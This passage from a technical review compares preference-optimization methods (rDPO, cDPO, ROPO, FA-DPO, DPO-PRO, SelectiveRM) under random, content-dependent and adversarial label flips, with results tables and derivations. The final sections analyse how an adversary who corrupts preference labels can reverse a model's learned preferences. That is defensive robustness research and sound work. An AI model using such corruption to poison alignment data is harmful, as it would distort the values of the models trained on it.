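Accuracy can hide most of the damage at moderate flip rates. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports how often Pythia-2.8B ranked pairs from the helpful-harmless data correctly after training with random flips. Plain DPO scored 63.3% without added flips, 62.9% with 20% and 57.0% with 40%. Dr. DPO scored 66.2%, 64.2% and 58.8%. Random flips leave the more likely winner ahead, so margins can shrink a lot while accuracy falls only a little. Robustness to the added flips cannot explain all of Dr. DPO's lead, because it was already 2.9 points ahead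 without them, and its lead with them varied between 1.3 and 4.2 points without a steady trend.

### Independent tests of rDPO and cDPO

Liang and colleagues included both corrections among the baselines for ROPO. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, which contain general instructions, and on TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to judge the models' outputs against responses from an older OpenAI model for the first two datasets and against the chosen summaries for TL;DR. The following table gives the win rates in percent, in the order DPO / cDPO / rDPO.

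| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 / 76.3 / 87.0 | 86.2 / 63.6 / 84.5 | 82.7 / 58.9 / 83.2 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8 / 65.1 / 68.5 | 68.3 / 61.6 / 67.8 | 65.8 / 62.1 / 66.3 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0 / 59.4 / 62.4 | 56.8 / 56.6 / 54.4 | 49.6 / 49.4 / 52.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 60.5 / 54.0 / 57.8 | 56.2 / 55.4 / 57.0 | 54.0 / 54.2 / 55.9 |
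| Llama, Alpaca | 51.1 / 52.2 / 49.8 | 46.1 / 50.8 / 50.2 | 44.7 / 48.2 / 49.9 |
| Llama, TL;DR | 56.8 / 52.2 / 54.8 | 42.4 / 47.4 / 49.0 | 35.2 / 43.0 / 46.0 |

Without added flips, rDPO did worse than plain DPO in all six rows, by 1.9 points on average. With 20% flips, it did worse for Mistral and better for Llama. With 40% flips, it did better in every row, by 3.7 points on average. This pattern is expected because the correction removes little bias at low flip rates but still adds variance, while at high rates it removes enough bias to outweigh the added variance.

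Several of the differences are too small to interpret. For example, the 40% results for Mistral on the first two datasets differ by about half a point, which is less than the sampling error from the 805 test prompts alone. The 90.6% for plain DPO on UltraFeedback is a published score for another team's model and does not come from a run under the same conditions.

cDPO did worse than plain DPO in all nine comparisons with Mistral, by up to 23.8 points. With Llama it did better in six of nine, and on TL;DR with 40% flips it gained 7.8 points. Bias alone would always put it behind plain DPO. Its finite optimum for each label is a plausible reason for the gains, because it limits how far a policy can follow a flipped label. Plain DPO did deteriorate with longer training in the same study. On TL;DR with 20% flips, Mistral's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after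 three.

ROPO had the highest win rate in every setting, and on TL;DR it stayed between 75.8% and 79.2% at all flip rates. But it already led by 16 to 22 points on TL;DR without added flips. Liang and colleagues infer that the dataset already contains a lot of noise. Another possible reason is that ROPO adds new pairs in which the dataset's original responses are preferred to the model's own, a training signal that the other methods lack.

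A comparison of ROPO's parts, for Mistral on UltraFeedback, partly separates these effects. With 40% flips, replacing the DPO loss with the ROPO loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding new pairs lowered it to 87.7%. By these figures, the loss contributed about twice as much as filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without added flips, the ROPO loss alone scored 89.2%, below the published 90.6% for plain DPO.

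Luo and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2026, in which they gave both corrections the true rate of added flips. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds for each flip rate. They then used a separate reward model to compare each method's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of plain DPO trained on unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means a method did as well as that baseline.

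| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

rDPO improved on plain DPO by 3.5 to 5.5 points, well beyond the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points for these two methods. This replicates the advantage that Chowdhury and colleagues found, on another model and dataset. cDPO was worse than plain DPO at every rate, as its second shrinkage of the margins predicts.

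rDPO still fell ten points short of clean training at a flip rate of 30%. It should fall short, because unbiasedness does not restore the information that flips destroy. The rate it received may also have been too low. If 10% of the original labels were already flipped, adding 20% would give a total rate of 0.1 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 26%, and rDPO would correct for only 20%.

Other published results for "rDPO" need checking before they count as replications. For example, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the label-smoothing loss of cDPO under the name rDPO. The two losses have opposite effects on the margin, so a poor result with that formula would not show how well the unbiased loss works.

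### Better than clean labels

The last two methods in the table estimate which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or tied and mixes the losses for the three cases. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, keeps full weight on labels that agree with the policy and reduces the weight of those that strongly contradict it. Both scored above 50% at every flip rate, so the judge preferred their policies to one trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels.

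Correcting the added flips cannot explain a score above 50%, because even a perfect correction would only recover the original dataset. The methods also scored 53.8% and 52.8% without added flips. They may have corrected errors in the original labels or restrained the policy in ways the judge happened to reward.

A further measurement points towards the second explanation for PLC-DPO. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could measure how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped pairs. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, the share for PLC-DPO was 10%, 20% and 30%, the same as if the correction had been spread at random. For RW-DPO it was 26%, 43% and 51%. The two methods still had almost the same average win rate, 54.0% and 54.1%, so a high win rate on flipped data is poor evidence that a method has found the flips.

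### DPO-PRO at three noise levels

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO, which trains on the worst plausible preference probability, against plain DPO and Dr. DPO, but not against rDPO or cDPO. They used a reward model to give every UltraFeedback pair a clean win probability, then applied the flip formula to it with rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. They trained Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and compared its responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. They ran DPO-PRO with three values of its setting ρ, where larger values make it more cautious.

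| Method | Reward model: 0 / 0.3 / 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini: 0 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 28.2 / 21.8 | 43.8 / 36.2 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 29.1 / 21.4 | 44.9 / 38.8 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 27.8 / 22.0 | 43.2 / 35.2 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 / 27.7 / 23.2 | 41.7 / 33.3 / 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 27.0 / 24.1 | 40.3 / 33.5 / 28.0 |

On clean data, DPO-PRO did better than plain DPO for the two smaller values of ρ when judged by the reward model, but GPT-4o-mini's judgments favored plain DPO over all three versions. At a flip rate of 0.3, plain DPO beat every version of DPO-PRO under both judges. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperforms the baselines at all noise levels on the reward-model measures, but their results at 0.3 contradict this.

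DPO-PRO was consistently ahead only at a flip rate of 0.6, which lies outside the random-flip model because a rate above one half reverses every preference. A policy that learns from such labels learns to produce the worse responses, so a method that learns less from its labels has an advantage. The result shows some protection against data that are mostly wrong, but it is not evidence for DPO-PRO at flip rates below one half.

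In a second task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and plain DPO won 55.0%. At a noise rate of 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and plain DPO won 45.0%. But adding noise raised DPO-PRO's win rate by 28.6 points and Dr. DPO's by 14.8. Random flips remove information, so gains this large suggest that the evaluation varied widely from run to run, or that both methods were badly tuned for the clean data.

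### Does the error grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)?

None of these language-model experiments tests the predicted growth of the error. Chowdhury and colleagues used one flip rate and one dataset size on IMDb. Liang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues varied the flip rate but kept the size of each dataset fixed. Win rates also have no known relation to the error in the parameters.

The simulations by Luo and colleagues come closer because they measure that error directly. Clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, margins are linear in 10 or 50 Gaussian features, and each dataset has 2,000 or 8,000 pairs. The table below gives the relative parameter error under random flips, averaged over 12 settings with 100 simulated datasets each. The next-to-last column divides rDPO's error by 0.162, the error of ordinary training on the correct labels.

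| Flip rate ε | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Likelihood correction | rDPO error ÷ 0.162 | 1/(1 − 2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.212 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.289 | 1.87 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.404 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.634 | 4.12 | 5.00 |

Plain DPO's error is always above 2ε, which agrees with the bias calculated earlier, since flips shrink the learned parameters to at most 1 − 2ε times their true length. cDPO is worse than plain DPO at every flip rate. The likelihood correction is slightly more accurate than rDPO at every rate, as expected when the model is correct, even though the 2023 analysis could not prove an error bound for it at high flip rates.

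Up to a flip rate of 30%, rDPO's error grows a little faster than 1/(1 − 2ε). The exact calculation for single pairs predicts this, because flips increase the error more when one response is clearly better. At 40%, the error grows more slowly than the formula, probably because Luo and colleagues chose the assumed flip rate by the loss on clean validation labels. This tuning can reduce variance by allowing some bias, while the theorem assumes that rDPO uses the true rate.

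The agreement is encouraging, but the simulations were not designed to test the formula, and they use a linear model with the right features. A direct test would set the assumed flip rate to the true rate and vary both the flip rate and the number of pairs. At a flip rate of 25%, for example, the theorem's factor is 2, so rDPO should need about four times as much data as DPO on clean labels, and somewhat more when many pairs are clear-cut. The simulations include two dataset sizes that differ by a factor of four, but the errors reported for each flip rate are averaged over both sizes.

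## Flip rates that differ from pair to pair

Experimenters who add flips to a dataset usually apply the same rate to every pair, but annotators' own mistakes are unlikely to be so uniform. Annotators are much more likely to confuse two long answers about tax law than to misread a one-line answer, especially at the end of a working day.

### Instance-dependent and asymmetric flips

Flips are instance-dependent if their probability depends on the prompt and the two responses. Each pair i then has its own flip rate ε_i, and the flip formula becomes p̃_i = ε_i + (1 − 2ε_i)p_i.

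These flips can still be symmetric within each pair. Asymmetric flips need two rates. If ε_A is the chance that a choice of A becomes a label for B, and ε_B the chance of the opposite error, then

p̃ = (1 − ε_A)p + ε_B(1 − p).

Errors are symmetric when an annotator skims two long answers and mixes them up, but asymmetric when an annotator prefers the shorter answer and tends to mark the longer one because length looks like thoroughness.

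### One average rate for two groups

Suppose half the pairs in a dataset contain short answers, which annotators never misread, and the other half contain long answers, whose labels have a symmetric flip rate of 0.4. In every pair, the better response wins 90% of clean comparisons. rDPO uses the average flip rate, 0.2, for all pairs.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| True flip rate | 0 | 0.4 |
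| Noisy win probability | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Margin learned by plain DPO | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| Probability that rDPO tries to match | 1.17 | 0.63 |
| Margin learned by rDPO | No finite margin | 0.55 |

The true margin is 2.20 in both groups. For the short answers, rDPO corrects for flips that never happened, so its target probability is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.17, which no finite margin can reach. For the long answers, it corrects too little, so the learned margin is a quarter of the true one. Plain DPO does recover the true margin for the short answers.

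The two targets average 0.9, the correct value. If a policy had to assign the same margin to both groups, rDPO with the average rate would therefore learn the right one. For a log-linear policy, the harm depends on how flip rates relate to the features. At the true parameters, the average rDPO gradient should be zero, but with an average rate ε̄ it is

2β/(1 − 2ε̄) · average of (ε_i − ε̄)(p_i − ½)u_i,

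where u_i is the difference between the two responses' features. This vanishes if the flip rate is unrelated to the features and the strength of preference. A language model can easily distinguish long answers from short ones, so flips that depend on length will generally bias it.

If every pair's flip rate were known, both rDPO and the likelihood correction could recover the true margin, but rDPO would be much less precise. Suppose that the two groups share one parameter, all pairs affect it equally and preferences are nearly even. If the flip rate is 0.4 for the long answers and 0 for the rest, rDPO needs 13 times as much data as training on clean labels, because it multiplies the noise in the long-answer labels by 5. Discarding the long answers would only double the amount of data needed. The likelihood correction needs 1.9 times as much, since it gives the noisy labels little weight.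 This is a strong reason to prefer the likelihood correction to rDPO when rates vary widely.

### What survives when rates vary

The better response in each pair still wins more often if flips are symmetric and every flip rate is below one half, because p̃_i − ½ = (1 − 2ε_i)(p_i − ½) and 1 − 2ε_i is positive. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved the corresponding result for classification, that a method that approaches the best possible classifier on the noisy distribution also approaches it on the clean one.

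A policy with near-optimal accuracy on noisy labels can still be further from optimal on clean ones. Ranking a pair the wrong way round lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1| on clean labels and by 1 − 2ε_i times that amount on noisy labels. If some pairs have a flip rate of 45%, a policy one percentage point below the best possible accuracy on noisy labels could be ten points below the best possible accuracy on clean labels.

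Asymmetric flips can reverse a pair even when both rates are below one half. A stays ahead only if

p > (½ − ε_B)/(1 − ε_A − ε_B).

With ε_A = 0.3 and ε_B = 0.1, as in the earlier example, A has to win more than 67% of clean comparisons to win most of the noisy ones.

Information about the strength of preferences is more easily lost. With a single flip rate, stronger preferences always have higher noisy win probabilities. With varying rates, a pair with p = 0.7 and no flips has a noisy probability of 0.70, while a pair with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.4 has 0.58, so the weaker preference looks stronger. Menon and colleagues also studied ranking, which here means ordering pairs by how likely A is to win. Their guarantee covers a broad class of noise but not every kind. For symmetric flips, one sufficient condition is easy to derive. If the flip rate depends only on the strength of the preference,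 stays below one half and never rises as the preference becomes clearer, then p̃ increases with p, which preserves the order. Flips caused by close calls meet this condition, but flips caused by long answers don't, because their rate depends on length.

When pairs share parameters, flip rates that vary between pairs can also make a policy prefer the wrong response in new pairs. Suppose correctness adds 2.20 to a response's reward and politeness adds 0.85. In clean comparisons between responses that differ in only one of these traits, the correct response then wins 90% of the time and the polite one 70%. The pairs that test correctness contain long technical answers and have a flip rate of 0.4, while the pairs that test politeness have no flips. Plain DPO learns 0.32 for correctness and 0.85 for politeness, so it prefers a polite wrong answer to a rude correct one by 0.52, although the correct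 one should be ahead by 1.35.

Correcting at the average rate makes this worse. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, rDPO uses a flip rate of 0.2 and learns 0.55 for correctness and 1.61 for politeness, so the wrong answer scores 1.06 higher. If every pair had a flip rate of 0.2, even plain DPO would give correctness more weight, at 1.05 against 0.49 for politeness.

Symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid loss, don't solve the problem in general. For a pair with flip rate ε_i, the average noisy loss is (1 − 2ε_i) times the clean loss, plus a constant. Training therefore minimizes a reweighted version of the clean loss, in which pairs with higher flip rates count less. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if a single policy minimizes the clean loss of every pair.

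### Why labels cannot reveal the rates

Even a single constant flip rate can't be estimated unless the pairs are connected in some way. When each pair has its own rate, a higher flip rate combined with a stronger preference can fit that pair's labels equally well. If flips are symmetric and their rates are below one half, the labels still show which response is better. They also set a minimum for the reward difference, ln(p̃/(1 − p̃)), but no maximum.

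Comparing several responses to the same prompt does not remove this freedom. Suppose one reward function fits all the labels if none were flipped. Doubling every reward fits them equally well if the flip rate is 25% for nearly even pairs, 19% for pairs whose clean win probability is 90% under the doubled rewards, and 8% for those at 99%. This pattern is plausible, because people make more mistakes on close calls. The method that identifies a constant rate fails under this pattern, because it relies on near-certain pairs keeping a steady share of wrong labels.

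The uncertain labels in Im and Li's model are ambiguous in the same way. The better response wins with probability σ(d/ω), where d is the true reward difference and ω measures uncertainty. With ω = 2, the labels could come from annotators who make many mistakes on close pairs, or from error-free Bradley-Terry choices with rewards half as large.

For asymmetric flips, even the direction of a preference is ambiguous. Suppose that r(A) and r(B) are the true rewards, but annotators' errors favour long answers, so the probability of a label for A is

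p̃ = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b[length(A) − length(B)]),

with b above zero. Define a new reward r′(y) = r(y) + b · length(y). Without any flips, r′ gives exactly the same probability for every pair, however many labels there are and however the pairs overlap. The labels therefore cannot distinguish a consistent error in favour of length from a real preference for it.

A flip model can also produce these biased probabilities. It does so if choices of the longer answer, A, never flip and choices of B flip at rate (p̃ − p)/(1 − p). For a length bonus of 0.41 and two equally good answers, that rate is 20%, which gives the longer answer 60% of the labels. With this bonus, the rate stays below one third however much the answers differ in quality, well under the usual limit of one half.

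Choosing between accounts that fit the labels equally well requires information from outside the labels. An audit can estimate separate flip rates for long and short answers if careful readers relabel enough pairs in each group. A designer could also assume that length affects errors but not rewards. Only one account would then fit the labels, but its accuracy would depend on whether length really doesn't matter to people.

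### Flipping-aware DPO

Xu and colleagues propose such a structure in flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). They use the likelihood correction with a separate flip rate for each pair and estimate each rate by logistic regression, ε_i = σ(ω · h_i + ω₀). The vector h_i contains features of the pair, and ω and ω₀ are fitted during training.

The features are based on each response's length, its perplexity (how unexpected the text is to a language model), and the policy's implicit reward for it. Length is included because long texts demand more of the annotator, and perplexity on the grounds that unusual text is harder to understand. For each property, the model uses its average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them. The formula for perplexity uses the log-probability of the entire response, which falls as the response gets longer, so this feature also partly measures length.

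All of the features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the estimated flip rate can depend on how much the lengths differ but not on which response is longer. FA-DPO can therefore model annotators who read long responses carelessly, but not annotators who tend to mark the longer response as better.

Using the size of the margin as a feature brings back part of the identification problem. If flip rates can fall as margins grow, large rewards with many flips on close pairs can explain the same labels as smaller rewards with fewer flips. The logistic form narrows the possibilities somewhat, but nothing about human error implies that form.

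Unlike the random-flip model, FA-DPO allows flip rates above one half. The gradient weight of the likelihood correction then becomes negative, so training favours the response that the label rejects. At an estimated rate of 0.8, the weight is −0.30 when the margin z is zero and −0.21 when the policy agrees with the label at z = 2.2. At a rate of 0.5, the weight is zero and the pair has no effect. Negative weights let FA-DPO correct labels that are more likely wrong than right, but they can also reverse correct labels if the flip model is mistaken. Allowing rates above one half also brings back the ambiguity between ε and 1 − ε, which the random-flip model avoids by keeping ε below one half.

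Training starts with a warm-up of plain DPO. Then, for each batch of pairs, the algorithm updates the flip model for some steps with the policy fixed, and then updates the policy with the flip model fixed. The warm-up matters because, as with *RE-PO*, the estimated flip rates cannot change while all margins are zero. In a test with 20% flips, accuracy was between 77% and 85% without the warm-up and between 97% and 99% with it.

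### What the FA-DPO theorems assume

Patrini and colleagues showed that the likelihood-corrected loss has the same minimizer as the loss on clean labels. The consistency theorem applies this result to each pair, so it requires that the true flip rates are known, that none of them is exactly one half, and that the policy is flexible enough to match the clean probabilities.

The convergence theorem instead assumes that the policy's clean win probabilities are exactly right. Under that assumption, gradient descent on the flip model approaches the true parameters, and the squared error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The features must be bounded and vary in every direction. The proof also requires every clean probability to differ from one half by some minimum amount, because the label on an evenly matched pair carries no information about that pair's flip rate.

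Xu and colleagues' proof also supports convergence only from a starting point near the true parameters, which is a narrower result than they state. The proof calculates the curvature at those parameters. The loss used to fit the flip model is not convex, although they describe the fitting as a convex logistic regression, because it has the same form as the likelihood correction with the roles of p and ε exchanged.

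Each theorem thus assumes that what the other half of the algorithm is supposed to learn is already known. Neither theorem shows that alternating updates find both the flip rates and the preferences when both are unknown at the start, and the identification problem rules out any such guarantee without further assumptions.

### Tests with flips that follow a rule

To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues created flips with a randomly initialized logistic model of the same kind. They reversed a label whenever the modelled flip probability exceeded 0.8, and adjusted the model until it reversed the desired share of the data. The features therefore fully determine which labels flip, so the flip rate is effectively 1 for some pairs and 0 for the rest.

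This is a different problem from random flips with varying rates below one half. In the affected pairs, the better response is always labeled as the worse one, so methods that rely on most labels being correct should fail there. But anyone who discovers the rule can recover the clean dataset by reversing those labels.

This account fits the results on HH_Golden, a dataset in which chosen and rejected responses differ markedly in style. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small language model, on clean test pairs. A policy that learned the flipping rule along with the preferences would score about 100% minus the percentage of labels flipped.

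| Share of flips | 100% minus share | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| 20% | 80 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| 30% | 70 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 99.0 |
| 40% | 60 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

DPO and cDPO stay within 4 points of the accuracy of a policy that has learned the flips. rDPO does better with few flips, but it loses its advantage at 30% flips and falls below plain DPO at 40%. ROPO, whose loss and filter are meant to resist noisy labels, also drops to 62.0% accuracy at 40% flips. On UltraFeedback, plain DPO falls from 61.8% accuracy at 10% flips to 51.9% at 40%, while FA-DPO stays between 67% and 71%.

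The gains in accuracy don't always carry over to the policies' responses. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's win rate beat the best competing method's by only 0.7 to 3.3 points, and a test on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. At 40% flips, the gains were clearer for the larger models. FA-DPO's win rate was 68.5% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 56.1% for the best alternative, and 59.0% with Mistral-7B, compared with 45.0%.

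In the runs with added flips, Xu and colleagues made the test somewhat harder for FA-DPO by giving it only the length features. It still had an advantage, because its flip model came from the same logistic family as the process that created the noise. The experiments show that FA-DPO can discover a regular pattern of reversed labels, but not how well it estimates moderate flip rates or whether human errors follow a pattern it could represent.

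### Weights and filters without an explicit flip rate

A different approach is to learn how much each label should count. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, start from the two-rate formula for asymmetric flips. If labels for A have weight g_A and labels for B have weight g_B, weighted DPO learns

z = ln(p̃/(1 − p̃)) + ln(g_A/g_B).

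The weights therefore undo the flips if g_A/g_B equals the clean odds divided by the noisy odds. In the example where asymmetric flips reduce A's win probability from 0.6 to 0.46, a label for A has to count 1.76 times as much as a label for B.

That ratio contains the clean odds, which are what we want to learn. Qu and colleagues prove that a two-level procedure finds suitable weights if an outer loop can judge the resulting policy by the clean win probabilities. Their practical method, PACMR-DPO, has no clean labels, so it translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then adjusts the weights to keep the policy's more confident preferences the same for the reworded prompt.

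The theorem does not cover this substitute, and checking consistency does not reveal every bias. A policy that always favours the longer response is perfectly consistent, because rewording the prompt leaves both responses unchanged.

The experiments used uniform random flips, so they tested the weighting but not the two-rate model that motivates it. On summaries of Reddit posts, PACMR-DPO beat plain DPO in 61% to 62% of comparisons at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, while rDPO beat it in 45% to 54%. At 20%, unflipped labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. At 40% the averages were 0.56 and 0.41, and on the helpful-harmless data they were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

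SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues developed for reward models that score one response at a time, instead leaves out suspicious labels. It uses optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between a labelled response and a prediction is the distance between their texts in a language model's representation space plus the difference between the label and the predicted score. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share κ of the data, so it tends to leave out labels that disagree with the predictions for similar texts.

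Pan and colleagues bound the error on clean labels by the transport cost plus a term that grows with the noise rate. For partial matching, the bound covers only the responses that the method keeps. The bound is tighter if the discarded labels are the wrong ones, but the theorem does not prove that they are. The bound also requires a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Pan and colleagues suggest two losses for reward models, and one of them, the squared loss, does not satisfy it.

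In tests with artificially flipped labels, SelectiveRM had a lower squared error than ordinary training on all three datasets (0.063 instead of 0.083 on HelpSteer, 0.107 instead of 0.120 on UltraFeedback, and 0.057 instead of 0.089 on PKU-SafeRLHF). The best competing methods reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Much of the improvement is therefore not specific to optimal transport. The best κ was roughly one minus the noise rate, so the user still needs an estimate of the overall rate.

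SelectiveRM depends on similar texts having mostly correct labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail if errors resemble the regular patterns of clean data. For instance, if annotators consistently misjudge long technical answers, similar answers will have the same labelling error. *k*-nearest-neighbour classification, which assigns an example the majority label among similar ones, has a related weakness. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* points out that the classical version is not consistent when the flip rate depends on the class, so it may not approach the best classifier even as the amount of data grows.

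### Content-dependent noise in simulated control tasks

With simulated robots, experimenters know the true reward and can choose exactly which comparisons to corrupt. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this setting to compare uniform flips with several kinds of content-dependent flips at the same overall rates. They trained the robots with RIME, a method designed to detect uniform flips. RIME keeps labels that roughly agree with the current reward model and reverses those that strongly contradict it.

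At a noise rate of 10%, content-dependent flips led to a lower average return than uniform flips in 20 of 24 comparisons. The size of the effect varied widely, and each average comes from only five runs. The table below gives average returns for two tasks (higher is better). "Similar movements" means flips fell mostly on pairs of similar movement sequences. "Small predicted margin" means the experimenters flipped the labels of the pairs for which the reward model predicted the smallest difference.

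| Task and noise rate | Uniform | Similar movements | Small predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 |
| HalfCheetah, 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| HalfCheetah, 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 |
| Walker, 10% | 848 | 777 | 918 |
| Walker, 30% | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| Walker, 40% | 120 | 360 | 113 |

Errors on similar movements can do less damage than uniform errors because confusing two nearly equal options loses little reward. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the smallest predicted margins can do far more damage, because a small predicted margin may only mean that the reward model has not yet learned the difference. The reversed labels then always train it toward the wrong preference. RIME is also unlikely to catch them, since it flags labels that strongly contradict its predictions.

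Methods without protection against noise often matched or beat RIME. Across the types and rates of noise, RIME did not give the best result in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to label the comparisons. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, a 7-billion-parameter model mislabelled 46% of the pairs. Training on its labels still gave a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform flips at the same rate, because most of the errors involved nearly identical images. But training on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, which had an error rate of 7%, gave a return of −158, worse than the −22 for uniform flips at that rate. The results for the larger models come from single runs, so this reversal could be due to chance.

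## Random flips compared with adversarial corruption

Content-dependent errors can do more harm than uniform ones because they concentrate on particular kinds of pairs. They do the most harm when someone chooses which labels to flip. Papers on robustness call this person an adversary, who could be a dishonest annotator or someone with access to the stored dataset.

### From random flips to an adversary

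Zhou and colleagues define adversarial corruption of a fraction α as an adversary inspecting all n pairs and their labels, then setting the labels of up to αn pairs to any value. Individual pairs have no flip rate. Only the total number of corrupted labels is limited, so the adversary can corrupt only one kind of pair.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) allows the adversary to alter the responses as well as the labels. This matters because the learner uses the responses to determine how the two in each pair differ. If no pair in the dataset differs in politeness, the adversary cannot teach the policy anything about politeness without rewriting responses. Altered responses can also make the data's coverage look better or worse than it is.

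The theorem for *Square χPO*, the method with a guarantee for neural policies, covers a weaker threat, Huber corruption. Each label comes from the annotator's true choice distribution with probability 1 − α, and otherwise from an unknown distribution that can differ from pair to pair. The labels that come from this other distribution are selected at random. Mandal and colleagues also call their model Huber contamination, although their adversary sees the data before acting.

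Huber corruption includes many accidental annotator errors. Random flips at rate ε are the case where α = ε and the other distribution is the true one with the two responses swapped. Flip rates can also vary or be asymmetric, as long as none exceeds α.

### An error floor

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and 100 of them test one feature, such as whether an answer cites a source. In each of these 100 pairs, answer A has the feature, answer B lacks it, and A wins 90% of clean comparisons. The table below shows the expected labels for these pairs under different kinds of error.

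| Kind of error | Labels for A, out of 100 | Clean win probabilities that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.90 |
| Random flips at a known rate of 10% | 82 | 0.90 |
| Huber corruption with α = 10%, worst case | 81 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Adversary with α = 10% who changes 80 labels | 10 | Any |

Random flips reverse about 100 of the 1,000 labels, but only about 10 of those concern this feature. The flip formula recovers the clean probability, (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. An adversary who can also change 100 labels can make 80 of those changes here, leaving 10 labels for A and 90 for B, as honest annotators would produce if A's clean win probability were 0.1. A learner who knows that α is 10% still cannot tell whether the adversary changed 80 of these labels or none.

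Random flips slow learning down, but corruption leaves an error that more data of the same kind does not remove. With 100,000 pairs, 10,000 test the feature. The adversary needs 8,000 changes, and the budget allows 10,000. The true margin is 2.20 in one case and −2.20 in the other, so any margin that a method learns is wrong by at least 2.20 in one of them.

Labels from another source can remove it. The majority of five trusted labels on pairs with this feature would favour the right response 99% of the time, if the adversary cannot alter them.

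The size of the floor depends on coverage. If more of the pairs test the feature, the same 100 changes have less effect:

| Pairs that test the feature | Clean labels for A | Labels for A after 100 changes | Margin learned by plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 1.39 |
| 500 | 450 | 350 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 225 | 125 | 0 |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | −0.41 |

If a fraction s of the pairs tests a feature, the adversary can change A's share of the labels on those pairs by α/s. Here, that is enough to reverse the preference when fewer than a quarter of the pairs test the feature.

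The rDPO correction does not protect against adversarial flips, because its loss is unbiased only on average over random flips. Suppose the assumed flip rate is 10%, and 10% of the labels prefer A while 90% prefer B. The target probability for A is then (0.1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0. Plain DPO stops at a margin of −2.20, but rDPO has no finite optimal margin and keeps moving the policy towards B. The theorems of Chowdhury and colleagues assume independent flips at a known rate, so their guarantees don't cover adversarial flips.

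### Trimmed likelihood

Mandal and colleagues first fit a reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward parameters and the fraction 1 − α of the data that together give the highest likelihood. This leaves out the labels that fit worst. Finding the best combination is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the most likely labels under the current parameters and refitting the parameters to those labels. It stops when a round improves the total log-likelihood by less than a small threshold, and Mandal and colleagues prove that the result is close to a stationary point.

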